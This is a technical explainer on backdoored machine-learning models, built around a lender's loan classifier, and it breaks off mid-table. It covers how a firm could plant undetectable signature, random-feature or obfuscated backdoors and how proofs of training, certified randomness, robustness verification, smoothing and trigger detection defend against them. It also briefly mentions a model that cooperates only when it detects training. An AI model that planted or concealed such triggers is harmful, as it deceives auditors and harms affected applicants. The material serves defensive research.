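Testing can settle the question if there are few enough possible inputs to check them all. Suppose the lender removes names and addresses, and reduces each application to one of 100 bands for the loan amount, one of 50 bands for income and one of 80 ages. That leaves 400,000 possible applications. At 0.3 seconds per proof, one machine could prove the decisions on all of them in about 33 hours. Eight billion applications would take one machine about 76 years, or a thousand machines about a month.

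The circuit has to enforce the restriction. If it accepted an income of 42,000.0013 dollars, someone could hide a trigger in the extra digits. Rounding the request for 20,013 dollars to 20,000 before it reaches the model removes digits that could contain a trigger, as long as the proof includes the rounding.

Publishing all 400,000 decisions would also reveal everything the model does. To avoid that, the lender could publish a single proof that the complete list obeys a stated rule, for example that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. The auditor then has to choose the rules carefully, because the list could contain a strange decision that none of them forbids.

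Some models are simple enough to analyse without trying every input. A linear score, for example, multiplies each field by a fixed weight, adds up the results and approves the application if the total is above a threshold. If the weight on the requested amount is −0.0001 per dollar, changing the last two digits can move the score by at most 0.0099. The change can therefore affect the decision only for applications within 0.0099 of the threshold, whatever the other fields contain. An inspector can check a small decision tree in a similar way, by following every path from the top to a decision.

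Every step from the raw application to the decision has to be this simple. A random Fourier feature network also ends in a linear score, but its backdoor is in the features that feed the score. A lender that runs a scanned identity card through a large network and then applies a simple rule to the result gets little protection from the rule.

Even for larger models, the impossibility results allow narrower guarantees. Dahlem and Vieira point out that the theorems rule out distinguishing a backdoored model from a clean one without a reference, but not proving that the weights have a particular structure relative to a public standard. Such a proof covers every input, but only for the kind of hidden behaviour that the structure excludes.

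## Proofs of training and proofs about every input

The lender has two ways to show applicants something about decisions it hasn't made yet. It can prove how the training firm arrived at the committed weights, or it can prove that the model obeys a rule on every application in some region. Undetectable backdoors interfere with both, although an honest firm can avoid part of the problem.

### Proving each step of the training

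Gradient descent starts from some initial weights $w_0$ and repeats one operation, often thousands of times. At step $t$, the firm takes a batch of examples $B_t$, works out the gradient of the loss on them and moves the weights:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla\ell(w_t;B_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a small number such as 0.01. A proof of training shows that a chain of these steps ends at the committed weights. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built one for image classifiers and simple recommender systems as the first half of ZKAudit, and in the loan case it would work like this:

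1. The firm commits to every training example and publishes the commitments in sorted order. It can no longer add, drop or change an example.
2. The firm and the lender fix the architecture, the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps, which together determine the circuit.
3. A public source of random bits decides the order in which training uses the examples, so that the firm can't choose an order that suits it.
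4. For each batch, the firm proves that it ran the network forwards, calculated the gradient backwards and updated the weights correctly, starting from the weights that the previous step produced.
5. The firm publishes a commitment to the final weights. The lender uses this as $c$, the commitment that appears in all its proofs of inference.

Training needs finer arithmetic than inference. Suppose the circuit keeps three decimal places, and a gradient of 0.08 meets a learning rate of 0.01. The weight should move by 0.0008, which is 0.8 of the smallest unit. If the circuit always rounds down, the weight never moves. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues made the circuit round to the nearest unit instead, which improved accuracy by up to 11%. To prove that $b$ is $a/c$ rounded to the nearest whole number, the prover shows that

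$$2a+c=2cb+r,\qquad 0\le r<2c.$$

With $a=8$ and $c=10$, the left side is 26, which is $20\times1+6$, so $b$ is 1.

A complete chain of proofs stops the firm from adding a signature check to the finished network, because that edit is not a gradient step. It also stops a contractor from adding one while converting the model to whole numbers, because training already used whole numbers.

### Where the random numbers come from

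Write $D$ for the committed data and $\rho$ for all the random numbers that training uses. Without further conditions, a proof of training establishes only that

$$\text{there exists } \rho \text{ such that } \mathrm{Train}(D;\rho)=w.$$

Doctored random numbers can also satisfy this. In the random-feature backdoor, the firm tampers only with how it draws the first layer, so every later step is correct and every proof is valid. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor stays undetectable even when the firm publishes its random numbers $\rho$.

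The same gap makes the signature backdoor possible. A firm that is free to choose $w_0$ can put the signature check in the starting weights. Gradient descent will usually leave the check intact, so the firm ends up with a valid proof of training for a backdoored model.

In one of the three remedies Goldwasser and colleagues give, the verifier supplies the random numbers as part of the input. The lender could send the firm a short random seed, which the circuit would expand into the starting weights by a public rule. Applicants would then have to consider whether the lender was honest. A lender that supplied the whole first layer could plant a trigger and keep the key, but with a short seed it would have to find a seed whose expansion happened to contain a trigger.

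Alternatively, the prover can show that it sampled the numbers properly. Nobody can prove that a given list of numbers is random, so the proof has to concern the process that produced it. For example, the seed could be a hash of the commitments to the data and the procedure. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that a hash function can replace their public source of random bits, under a slightly stronger assumption. The firm could still alter one training example and hash again, repeatedly, to look for a more useful seed, but it would gain very little because an honest draw has almost no chance of fitting any given key.

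The remaining remedy is for several servers to toss coins jointly. Each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are public, the servers open them and add the strings bit by bit, writing 1 where the total is odd and 0 where it is even. If the strings are 0110, 1011 and 0001, the result is 1100. One honest server is enough to make the result random, because the others had to choose their strings before seeing its string. The last server to open can work out the result first and refuse to open, so it can reject a result but not choose one. This gives it no more power than the firm that keeps hashing.

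Certified randomness also stops the firm from using the backdoor in networks whose first layer compresses the input, though for a different reason. An honest first layer of that kind contains suitable sign vectors by chance, so the weakness remains. But the firm no longer knows one, and finding one is as hard for the firm as for anyone else.

### What proofs of training cost

In 2024, ZKAudit took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision, to prove a training step on a single image, and 10 milliseconds to check the proof. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that an audit would cost as little as 10 dollars for a recommender system and 108 dollars for an image classifier.

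The table compares other systems. The figures for VeriML and zkDL come from *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). The figure for Kaizen comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and the figure for VeriLoRA comes from *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang). *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports its own measurements.

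| System | Work covered | Proving time | Time for 10,000 such steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriML | Small image network, batch of 128 | 16.7 seconds | 46 hours |
| zkDL | Network with 10 million parameters, batch of 64 | Under 1 second | Under 3 hours |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes | 104 days |
| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning a language model with 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds | 29 days |
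| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Fine-tuning on 2,048 tokens, smaller setting | 16.8 seconds | 47 hours |

The last column is calculated by multiplication. The steps and the hardware differ, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable, and even those are open to dispute. Peng and colleagues, for example, give tens of seconds for zkDL on a network of the same size. On either figure, a full proof would be practical for a lender with a small classifier. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports that a laptop checks a combined proof of 10,000 steps in 132 milliseconds.

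The two systems for language models cover only fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. The proof covers those matrices. If the original model already contained a trigger, the fine-tuned one probably does too.

Some systems save work with spot checks. In VeriML, according to Peng and colleagues, the trainer commits to the inputs and outputs of several training steps and proves only the steps that the verifier asks for. This is effective against a trainer who skimps on computation throughout training. But a firm needs just one dishonest step to write a signature check into the weights, and a verifier who checks 100 steps out of 10,000 has a 1% chance of checking that step.

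zkLLMPoT avoids the cost of proving training by not proving it, despite its title, which promises a "proof of training". The trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Liang and colleagues say openly that their statement leaves out the training steps. They report 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model. The order of events stops the trainer from fitting the model to the test, but for someone worried about backdoors this is a proof of inference, with all the limits of one.

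Nobody has proved the training of a leading language model from scratch. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to do it. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and procedure, and publish hashes of intermediate results as training ran. Independent devices would record the traffic between machines. An auditor would then pick steps for the developer to rerun and prove. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. By comparison, an earlier estimate they cite put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times.

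These are estimates for a system that doesn't exist. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a million parameters or more, which they say nobody has demonstrated. They presumably mean for floating-point arithmetic, which their design uses, since zkDL and VeriLoRA report proofs for larger models using whole numbers.

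The proposal also relies on sampling. If 1% of a result's entries are wrong, checking 4,605 random entries misses all the errors only about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, but if one entry per million is wrong, the check catches an error less than 0.5% of the time. Sampling is therefore adequate for the proposal's intended use, enforcing limits on how much computing a developer uses, but much less so for finding a few altered weights. Committing to the starting weights also doesn't show that they were drawn at random, so the developer would still need one of the three remedies.

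### Poisoned data and hired experts

A commitment to the training data shows which examples the firm used, but not whether any were poisoned. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list poisoning as a limitation of ZKAudit. Poisoning can install only rules that a network can learn from examples, but approving loan applications that contain a secret phrase is such a rule. Spectral tests would give the lender some chance of detecting the poisoning.

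The lender can also ask for proofs about the data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on randomly chosen examples to estimate what fraction of the data it flags. This helps when the unwanted material is common, but a sample will usually miss a handful of poisoned examples. ZKAudit could instead run a check on every example, but somebody would have to know what to look for.

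Proofs of training suit a client who knows exactly what to run and lacks only the computers. But many clients hire a firm because it knows how to train models, so the firm writes the procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this as the more serious problem, and they leave it open.

Suppose the firm's procedure includes a fixed table of numbers for the first layer, which the firm says has worked well for other lenders. The table could be the doctored layer from the random-feature backdoor. The proof would show that the firm used its table, but no expert reviewing the procedure could efficiently tell the table from one without a backdoor. The lender could insist that every such number come from a joint coin toss, but it would then lose any benefit of the firm's starting values, which are part of what clients pay for. A pre-trained model raises the same problem on a larger scale, because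 it is a table with millions or billions of entries.

### Proving a rule for a whole region

The other kind of evidence concerns what the model does and ignores where it came from. The usual property is local robustness. For an application $x_0$ and a distance $\varepsilon$, it requires that

$$h(x)=h(x_0)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x-x_0\|\le\varepsilon.$$

A single proof of this covers every application near $x_0$, including any triggered ones. Suppose a trigger hides in the lowest bits of a scanned identity card, changing each colour value by at most one step out of 255. A proof that allows every value to change by that much would show that no such trigger can reverse the decision on $x_0$. If the model has a trigger that does reverse it, the statement is false and the lender cannot prove it with a sound proof system, but the lender can still prove individual inferences from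 that model.

The region doesn't have to surround an existing application. "Nobody with an income below 10,000 dollars can borrow more than 50,000" is a claim about a box. Income runs from zero to 10,000, the amount runs from 50,000 to the maximum, and the other fields take any value. To prove the claim, the lender has to show that the score is negative everywhere in the box.

Verification tools do this by replacing the network with simpler bounds. Suppose that an input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and that the score is

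$$1.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

where a positive score means approval. Each ReLU can reach 1, so a tool that tracks only the range of each unit concludes that the score might fall to −0.5. CROWN, a method behind many current tools, encloses each unit between straight lines instead. On this interval $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(x+1)/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. The two lines add up to 1 whatever $x$ is, so the score is at least 0.5, and the tool has proved approval for infinitely many inputs at once.

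Straight-line bounds are sometimes too loose. Suppose two units both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the score is 0.4 plus one of them minus the other. The score is always 0.4, but the best lines guarantee only that it is at least −0.1. The tool can get the right answer by treating negative and positive $x$ separately, because a ReLU is exactly a straight line on each side of zero. Each split can double the number of cases, so 50 undecided units could produce $2^{50}$ cases.

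Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues point out in *Certified but Private* (2026) that settling every robustness question exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. CROWN without splitting runs in polynomial time, but it leaves some true claims unproved and can't reliably show that a claim is false. An applicant who doesn't get a certificate therefore learns very little.

### How far verification reaches

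*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2026 round of the annual competition for these tools. α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN-style bounds with splitting, won. Tools earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one, so guessing was likely to lower a tool's score.

The largest networks in the competition are still far smaller than today's language models, and their inclusion shows only that researchers are attempting to verify them. One benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and covers changes ranging from one pixel to all 150,528 colour values. Another uses vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models but have only two or three layers. The benchmark's designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers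 are hard to verify. The models classify about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and the tools have 100 seconds to decide whether changing every colour value by one step in 255 can alter an answer.

Some benchmarks cover rules that would suit a lender better than robustness does, such as the rule that a larger input always gives a larger output. A lender could use this rule to check the effect of income without listing every possible decision.

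Most tools model networks in exact arithmetic, but computers run them in floating point, where rounding can change which side of a decision boundary a nearby input falls on. The 2026 organisers therefore tested each claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on numerical details.

### Certificates for hidden weights

Ordinary verification tools need the weights. *FairProof* (2024) showed that an owner could issue fairness certificates in zero knowledge, but only for small networks on tabular data. Zhong and colleagues put its limit at about 100 parameters. Their system, PANDA, proves local robustness for networks with 2.9 million parameters. For their largest ReLU network, generating a proof took 226 seconds on one processor core, and checking it took about 10 seconds.

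PANDA saves work by searching for the straight lines outside the proof and proving only that they are valid. For a smooth S-shaped unit, a line lies above the curve throughout an interval if it is above the curve at both ends and at every point where the two have the same slope. The curve has any given slope at most at two points, so checking four points is enough.

PANDA runs 100 to 1,000 times slower than CROWN alone on the larger networks, and Zhong and colleagues tried it only on inputs that CROWN had already certified. For simplicity, their program uses cryptographic components that are not zero-knowledge. They estimate that zero-knowledge versions would raise the proving time by a small constant factor. They tested the effect of rounding by experiment but have not proved that it is harmless.

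Certifying each application looks feasible for the lender. Each proof took about 23 seconds for a network with two layers of 128 units, so one core would produce ten thousand certificates in less than three days. However, each certificate covers only the neighbourhood of its own application, and a firm that knew the certified distance could plant a trigger that needed a slightly larger change.

An applicant may also want to keep the application private. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan et al., 2026) describes a protocol that lets a model owner and a data owner compute a robustness bound together in 0.1 to 200 seconds, without revealing the model or the input to each other. The security proof assumes that both sides follow the protocol, so it gives little protection against a lender that cheats.

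### Why a checker of weights can't do everything

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose that an honest training algorithm produces robust models, and that someone can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor relative to it. Let $V$ be any efficient checker that reads a model's weights and answers 1 for "robust at $x_0$" or 0 otherwise. As before, $h$ is an honest model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. $V$ could serve as an auditor, so undetectability means that

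$$\left|\Pr[V(h)=1]-\Pr[V(\tilde h)=1]\right|\le\epsilon$$

for some negligible $\epsilon$. Every input to $\tilde h$ has a triggered neighbour, so the correct answer for $\tilde h$ is always 0. If $V$ accepts 95% of honest models, it also accepts about 95% of backdoored ones, and is wrong each time. If $V$ is sound and never accepts a model that isn't robust, the second probability is zero, so $V$ accepts almost no honest models either.

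The obstacle applies to every training algorithm if the checker can only submit queries, because the signature backdoor works on any model. A checker that reads the weights faces the obstacle only when a white-box undetectable backdoor exists. Obfuscated models are a good example. Honest ones can be robust, and the construction by Kalavasis and colleagues makes backdoored ones indistinguishable from them, so no efficient and sound checker can certify honest obfuscated models from their circuits alone. Random Fourier features are a weaker example, because even the honest networks aren't robust.

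The argument also works in reverse, which is more useful to the lender. If a sound and efficient tool certifies most models from some training procedure, nobody can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor relative to that procedure with triggers inside the certified distance. The tool could not certify a model with such a backdoor, and the missing certificates would reveal it. A lender that can accept some loss of accuracy therefore has a reason to order a small network trained to be easy to verify.

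### Evidence that the weights don't contain

The obstacle applies to checkers that receive only the model. An honest trainer can also provide evidence $\pi$ from the training, and the checker computes $V(h,\pi)$. Undetectability means that $h$ and $\tilde h$ look alike, but it doesn't imply that a dishonest firm can produce a matching $\pi$ for $\tilde h$.

A proof of training with certified randomness is evidence of this kind. An auditor can't reconstruct it from the weights, because the weights don't record where the random numbers came from. If a firm doctored its random numbers, they wouldn't match the seed or the joint coin toss, so the firm couldn't produce the proof. The checker can therefore accept honest models and reject backdoored ones even though the weights look the same. The proof establishes that the model came from the honest algorithm. If 95% of that algorithm's models are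 robust at $x_0$, the applicant can be about 95% confident that this one is, even though nobody has verified its robustness there.

A hint from the prover has this effect only if it contains something the auditor couldn't work out alone. PANDA's prover supplies the straight lines, but anyone with the weights could find them in polynomial time by running CROWN, so PANDA faces the same obstacle as any other efficient checker. A firm that delivers an obfuscated model, however, still has the original network. In principle, it could certify that network and then prove in zero knowledge that the obfuscated circuit computes the same function. A firm that had planted a trigger within the certified distance couldn't do this, because no network that computes the same function would be robust.

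## Reducing the harm without finding the backdoor

A lender that bought its model from an untrusted firm may have no proof of training, and its network may be too large to verify. Training the model further usually leaves a signature backdoor in place. The lender can still change how it uses the model, so that a trigger does less damage even if nobody finds it. Three such defences have proven guarantees, each under a different assumption: that a trigger changes the input only by a limited amount, that correct decisions follow a simple rule, or that the attacker can't choose the trigger.

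### Averaging over noisy copies

A digital signature stops working when a single bit of it changes. Smoothing, a defence that Goldwasser and colleagues analyse, takes advantage of this. The lender makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and averages the scores. In symbols, the smoothed model is

$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb{E}\,[h(x+t)],$$

where $h$ gives scores between −1 and 1, and each entry of $t$ is a Gaussian random number with standard deviation $\sigma$.

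Suppose the requested amount is the only field. The model approves requests up to 15,000 dollars (score 1) and refuses larger ones (score −1), except those between 20,012.50 and 20,013.50 dollars, which it also approves. If $\sigma$ is 100 dollars, only about 0.4% of the noisy copies of a request for 20,013 dollars land in that window. The smoothed score is $-1+2\times0.004=-0.992$, so the lender refuses the request. The table shows what happens to wider exceptions.

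| Width of the exception | Noise level $\sigma$ | Smoothed score at its centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar | 100 dollars | −0.99 |
| 50 dollars | 100 dollars | −0.61 |
| 1,000 dollars | 100 dollars | 1.00 |
| 1,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars | −0.23 |

Smoothing can remove legitimate exceptions as well as planted ones. If the lender did offer a special loan for requests between 20,000 and 20,050 dollars, smoothing would remove that exception from the model too. An exception spanning 1,000 dollars survives the weaker noise, and the stronger noise that removes it also blurs every real distinction of that size.

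The theorem has two parts. The first limits how fast the smoothed score can change:

$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(y)|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

This bound holds for any model whose scores stay between −1 and 1, even one built maliciously. The constant $e\sqrt2$ is about 3.84. One inequality in the published proof leaves out a cross term, but the bound is correct. Measuring the overlap of two bell curves directly gives a bound of the same form with a constant of about 0.8.

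The second part limits the loss of accuracy. If error means the average distance from the correct score, then

$$\text{error}(\bar h)\le\text{error}(h)+2L\sigma\sqrt d,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the input. This part assumes that the correct score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that applications are spread evenly over some region. Real applications aren't, but the lender can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on labelled examples instead of relying on the formula.

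Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which the original error is $\varepsilon$, $L$ is at most $d^{-3/4}$ and $\sigma$ is $\varepsilon d^{1/4}$. The error then at most triples, and a change of length up to about $0.065\,\varepsilon d^{1/4}$ moves the score by at most a quarter. For an input with 10,000 entries and an error of 0.1, the protected length is only 0.065, so the guarantee doesn't cover changing even one entry from 0 to 1, which has length 1. The better constant raises the protected length to about 0.31, and the input would need about a million entries for that length to reach 1.

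The lender also has to guess how large the trigger is. A firm that knows $\sigma$ can use a larger trigger, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that an error-correcting code would make the signature backdoor resistant to noise. For example, the firm could store each of 512 signature bits in the average of 294 colour values in a scanned card. Noise of $\sigma$ in each value moves that average by about $\sigma/17$. If $\sigma$ is two colour steps, a rough calculation suggests that shifting each value by at most one step would keep the signature readable in about 99% of noisy copies. The firm would have to protect the signed message in the same way. The trigger's total length is then far greater than $\sigma$, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, yet the trigger would be hard to see.

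Smoothing does not help with random-feature networks that have the cosine backdoor, because even honestly trained ones are very sensitive to small changes in the input. Noise strong enough to mask the key would bring the averaged output close to zero for every application, making the model useless to the lender.

Another weakness of smoothing is that it makes nearby answers agree without making them correct. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to all inputs near a chosen one. For example, a firm with a grudge against one family could make the model refuse every application resembling theirs. Overall accuracy would barely change, and the family would still be refused after smoothing because the answers being averaged would all be refusals.

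### Working out the answer from other applications

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead query the model on random applications from the whole population and reconstruct the applicant's answer from the results. They call this oblivious defence and compare it to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The underlying technique, random self-reduction, dates from the 1980s.

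Suppose the correct answer is always $3x$, in arithmetic that wraps around at 17, and the model is wrong on at most 10% of inputs. The firm has chosen those inputs, and one of them is 5, where the right answer is 15. To get the answer for input 5 safely, the lender picks a random number, say 9, and asks the model about 9 and about $5-9$, which wraps to 13. The model returns 10 and 5, which add up to 15.

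Each of the two queries, taken by itself, is a uniformly random number, so the answer to it is wrong at most 10% of the time, whatever the firm has planted. The sum of the two answers is therefore right at least 80% of the time. If the lender repeats this with 101 random numbers and takes the most common result, it will be wrong less than once in a billion attempts.

Incomes and loan amounts don't wrap around, so subtracting a random application from a real one might give a negative income. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore draw one random application from the permitted region, then draw a second on the line that runs from the applicant's application through the first. They choose the position of the second so that it is also uniformly distributed over the region.

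Picking the point evenly along the line would not achieve this. In a 100-dimensional ball, a point picked evenly along a radius is within half the radius of the centre 50% of the time, but that region contains only $2^{-100}$ of the ball's volume. A dishonest firm could therefore corrupt the model there without affecting measured accuracy.

If the correct score is linear, the scores at two points on a line determine the score everywhere on that line. Suppose the two random applications lie at distances 0.8 and 1.0 from the real one and have scores of 2.6 and 3.0. The score rises by 2 per unit of distance, so at distance zero it is 1.0. The lender repeats this with fresh pairs and takes the median of the estimates to protect against pairs that include a corrupted score.

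This process amplifies small errors. In the example, the estimate is $5\times2.6-4\times3.0$, so an error of 0.01 in each score can become an error of 0.09 in the estimate. With $d$ fields, random points tend to lie near the edge of the region and close to each other relative to their distance from the applicant, so errors grow by a factor of order $d$.

The number of queries doesn't depend on $d$. The lender also needs no labelled examples, whereas fitting a new linear model takes at least on the order of $d$ of them. The table compares this result with the paper's others. In its last column, $\delta$ is the error the lender will accept in the final answer.

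| Correct answers are close to | Result | New labelled examples | Accuracy needed from the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of $d$ fields | One answer | None | Within $\delta/20d$ on most inputs |
| A linear function plus harmless random noise | One answer | Some | Within about $\delta/d^{9/10}$ on most inputs |
| A polynomial of degree $k$ | One answer | None | Within $\delta/O(dk^2)^k$ on most inputs |
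| A sum of a few sizeable parities | A whole model | Some | Wrong on a very small share of inputs |

In the basic linear method, the firm can still decide where the answer falls within the margin $\delta$. The version with labelled examples removes this control by estimating the systematic bias the firm has introduced and subtracting it, so that the answers are correct on average for every application.

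### Cleaning a whole model

The last row of the table concerns yes-or-no fields, coded as 1 and −1. Any function of such fields is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the fields. For example, a rule that approves an applicant only if two fields are both 1 is

$$-\tfrac12+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_1x_2.$$

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume that every non-zero weight in the correct rule has size at least $\tau$, which is a half here. The lender queries the suspect model using Goldreich and Levin's standard algorithm, which lists the parities with large weights. Any sufficiently accurate model gives the same list, so the firm can't influence the list. The lender then throws away the suspect model's weights and estimates new ones from its own labelled loans.

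The result is a complete new model whose distribution is almost exactly the same whichever accurate model the firm supplied, which is how the paper defines security. Some decisions may still be wrong, but the firm has had practically no influence on which ones. The methods for single answers give a weaker guarantee of the same kind, allowing the firm some influence within the margin $\delta$. They have to run again for every application, but can take much less work than building a new model.

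The accuracy condition is severe. For yes-or-no decisions, the suspect model may be wrong on at most $(\tau/12)^2$ of inputs, which is 0.17% in the two-field example. The paper's main illustration is a decision tree whose depth is the logarithm of the number of fields, $d$, where $\tau$ can be as small as $2/d$. With 64 fields, the limit is about seven errors per million. To confirm with 95% confidence that the model met this limit, the lender would need to test it on more than 400,000 labelled loans and find no errors.

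All these methods also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a known region, and that the lender knows what kind of rule correct decisions follow. The lender can test the model's accuracy, but may have to accept the assumption about the rule without checking it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some such assumption is unavoidable. If correct answers have no structure, queries to the suspect model are no more useful than random labelled examples, and the lender could do just as well by training its own model.

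This makes oblivious defence of little use for the loan classifier. If a linear function of five fields describes good decisions, the lender can fit one from a few hundred past loans and doesn't need the firm. The method is more useful when there are thousands of fields and labelled examples are expensive.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Instead of repairing the answer, the lender could check each application for a trigger. Christiano and colleagues study this as a game about a class of possible models, such as all linear classifiers or all decision trees up to a certain size:

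1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an honest model $f$ from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks an input $x^*$ from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second model $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender sees the full model and has to say which it is.

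In the loan case, this describes a firm that takes on a customer with an ordinary application and then edits the model to approve him. The random choice in step 2 is essential because if attackers could pick the trigger themselves, they could make the honest and backdoored cases look exactly alike.

This condition also excludes the signature backdoor, whose triggers are specially made inputs that practically never occur by chance. Christiano and colleagues are more interested in the problem of a model that cooperates only when it detects signs of training. They acknowledge that nothing makes such a model's triggers random either.

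For a defender with unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For linear classifiers with five fields it is 6. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

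where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore do well if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one over the VC dimension, and otherwise can hardly beat a coin toss.

In the winning method, the defender retrains the model many times. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000. The defender draws 2,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect model and uses them to train a new model, which predicts the answer on the application. A batch has less than a 20% chance of including an input where $f$ and $f^*$ disagree, so most batches contain no labels changed by the backdoor. The defender repeats this with, say, 2,000 separate batches and rejects the application if most of the predictions contradict the suspect model's answer. For linear classifiers with five fields, the proof's bound gives the defender a success rate of about 99%.

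Rare triggers defeat random testing, but they make this defence easier, because a model from a simple class has to be very unusual to behave differently on only a tiny fraction of inputs. Even for a network with a VC dimension in the millions, a trigger that affected a fraction $2^{-256}$ of inputs would be rare enough for the defence to work. The obstacle is that the general method takes exponential time.

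If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from random examples, the defender can use it to make predictions, so the defence is efficient too. Christiano and colleagues show that the converse is false by constructing a class of random-looking functions that nobody can learn efficiently but that is easy to defend. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no similar function to switch to. Kaneko also builds a defence from a learning algorithm, but gives the defender labelled triggers, which are not available in this game.

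Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is easier than learning. When every input is an equally likely string of bits, an input reaches a given leaf at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. A change that affects almost no inputs must therefore involve a very deep leaf in either the honest tree or the altered one. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of random inputs reach depth 20 or more. By running the tree once on each input and rejecting those that reach this depth, a lender would catch at least 99.9% of triggers that changed the answer on no more than about one input in a trillion.

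The defence fails for general programs if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss against all circuits of polynomial size. Their attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to assign each input a bit that looks random. The attacker then "punctures" the key at $x^*$, producing a key that gives the right bit for every other input but reveals nothing about the bit at $x^*$. The attacker builds $f^*$ from the punctured key, writes in the wrong bit for $x^*$ and obfuscates the result.

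The wrong bit looks as plausible as the right one, and obfuscation hides that the program treats $x^*$ specially. A defender with the original key could recompute the bit and spot the trigger.

Neural networks from ordinary training lie somewhere between decision trees and obfuscated circuits, and nobody has shown whether they can be efficiently defended against backdoors. Christiano and colleagues leave the question open even for circuits of logarithmic depth.

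### Proving that the lender used the defence

The lender can commit to its suspect model as before and announce that it will answer with, for example, the smoothed score. The applicant's agent then needs a proof that the lender followed this procedure. The rest of this discussion is an inference from the theorems above, and none of these papers states it.

For smoothing with $N$ noisy copies, the lender would prove that there exist weights $w$ and a random string $r$ such that

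$$\mathrm{Com}(w;r)=c\quad\text{and}\quad y=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_w(x+t_i),$$

where a public rule expands a short seed into the noise $t_1,\dots,t_N$. The lender must not choose the seed. With 43 copies and a true average near zero, a lender that tried a million seeds could typically move the result by about 0.7 in the direction it wanted.

The three sources of trustworthy randomness that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest for training would also work here. If the lender and the applicant toss coins jointly, the applicant has to submit the application before the lender opens its committed string. Otherwise the applicant could learn the noise in advance and search for an application that benefits from it. If the lender and the applicant might collude, the seed also needs random bits from elsewhere, such as a public source.

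A proof of this kind also limits the scores of similar applications that nobody has submitted. The first part of the smoothing theorem holds for all weights, so the applicant's agent doesn't have to know anything about the committed model. Suppose the agent has a proof that a request for 20,000 dollars received a smoothed score of −0.6, with $\sigma$ equal to 100 dollars, and a stranger submits the same application but asks for 20,013 dollars. The extra 13 dollars can raise the true smoothed score by at most about 0.10. If both averages are within 0.1 of their true values, the stranger's score will be below −0.29, and the lender will refuse the request even if the model contains a signature check for exactly that amount.

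The agent learns this only if the lender reveals the score, or at least proves that it is below some threshold. The conclusion also covers only nearby applications. It doesn't show that the refusal is justified, since the firm may have corrupted the whole neighbourhood.

Oblivious defence would support the broader claim that the firm has almost no influence over the answer to any application. To make that claim, the lender would have to prove each repaired answer and also its model's accuracy on randomly drawn labelled examples. Applicants would still have to accept that correct decisions follow the assumed kind of rule, because no proof about the model can establish that. If the lender cleans the whole model, it can prove the repair once, commit to the new model and go back to ordinary proofs of inference.

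Proving takes longer the more times the procedure runs the model. These rough figures assume about 0.3 seconds per proof, which is how long the smallest neural network tested by South and colleagues took. The precision of a smoothed score is the margin within which the average falls 99% of the time.

| Procedure | Runs of the model per decision | Proving time |
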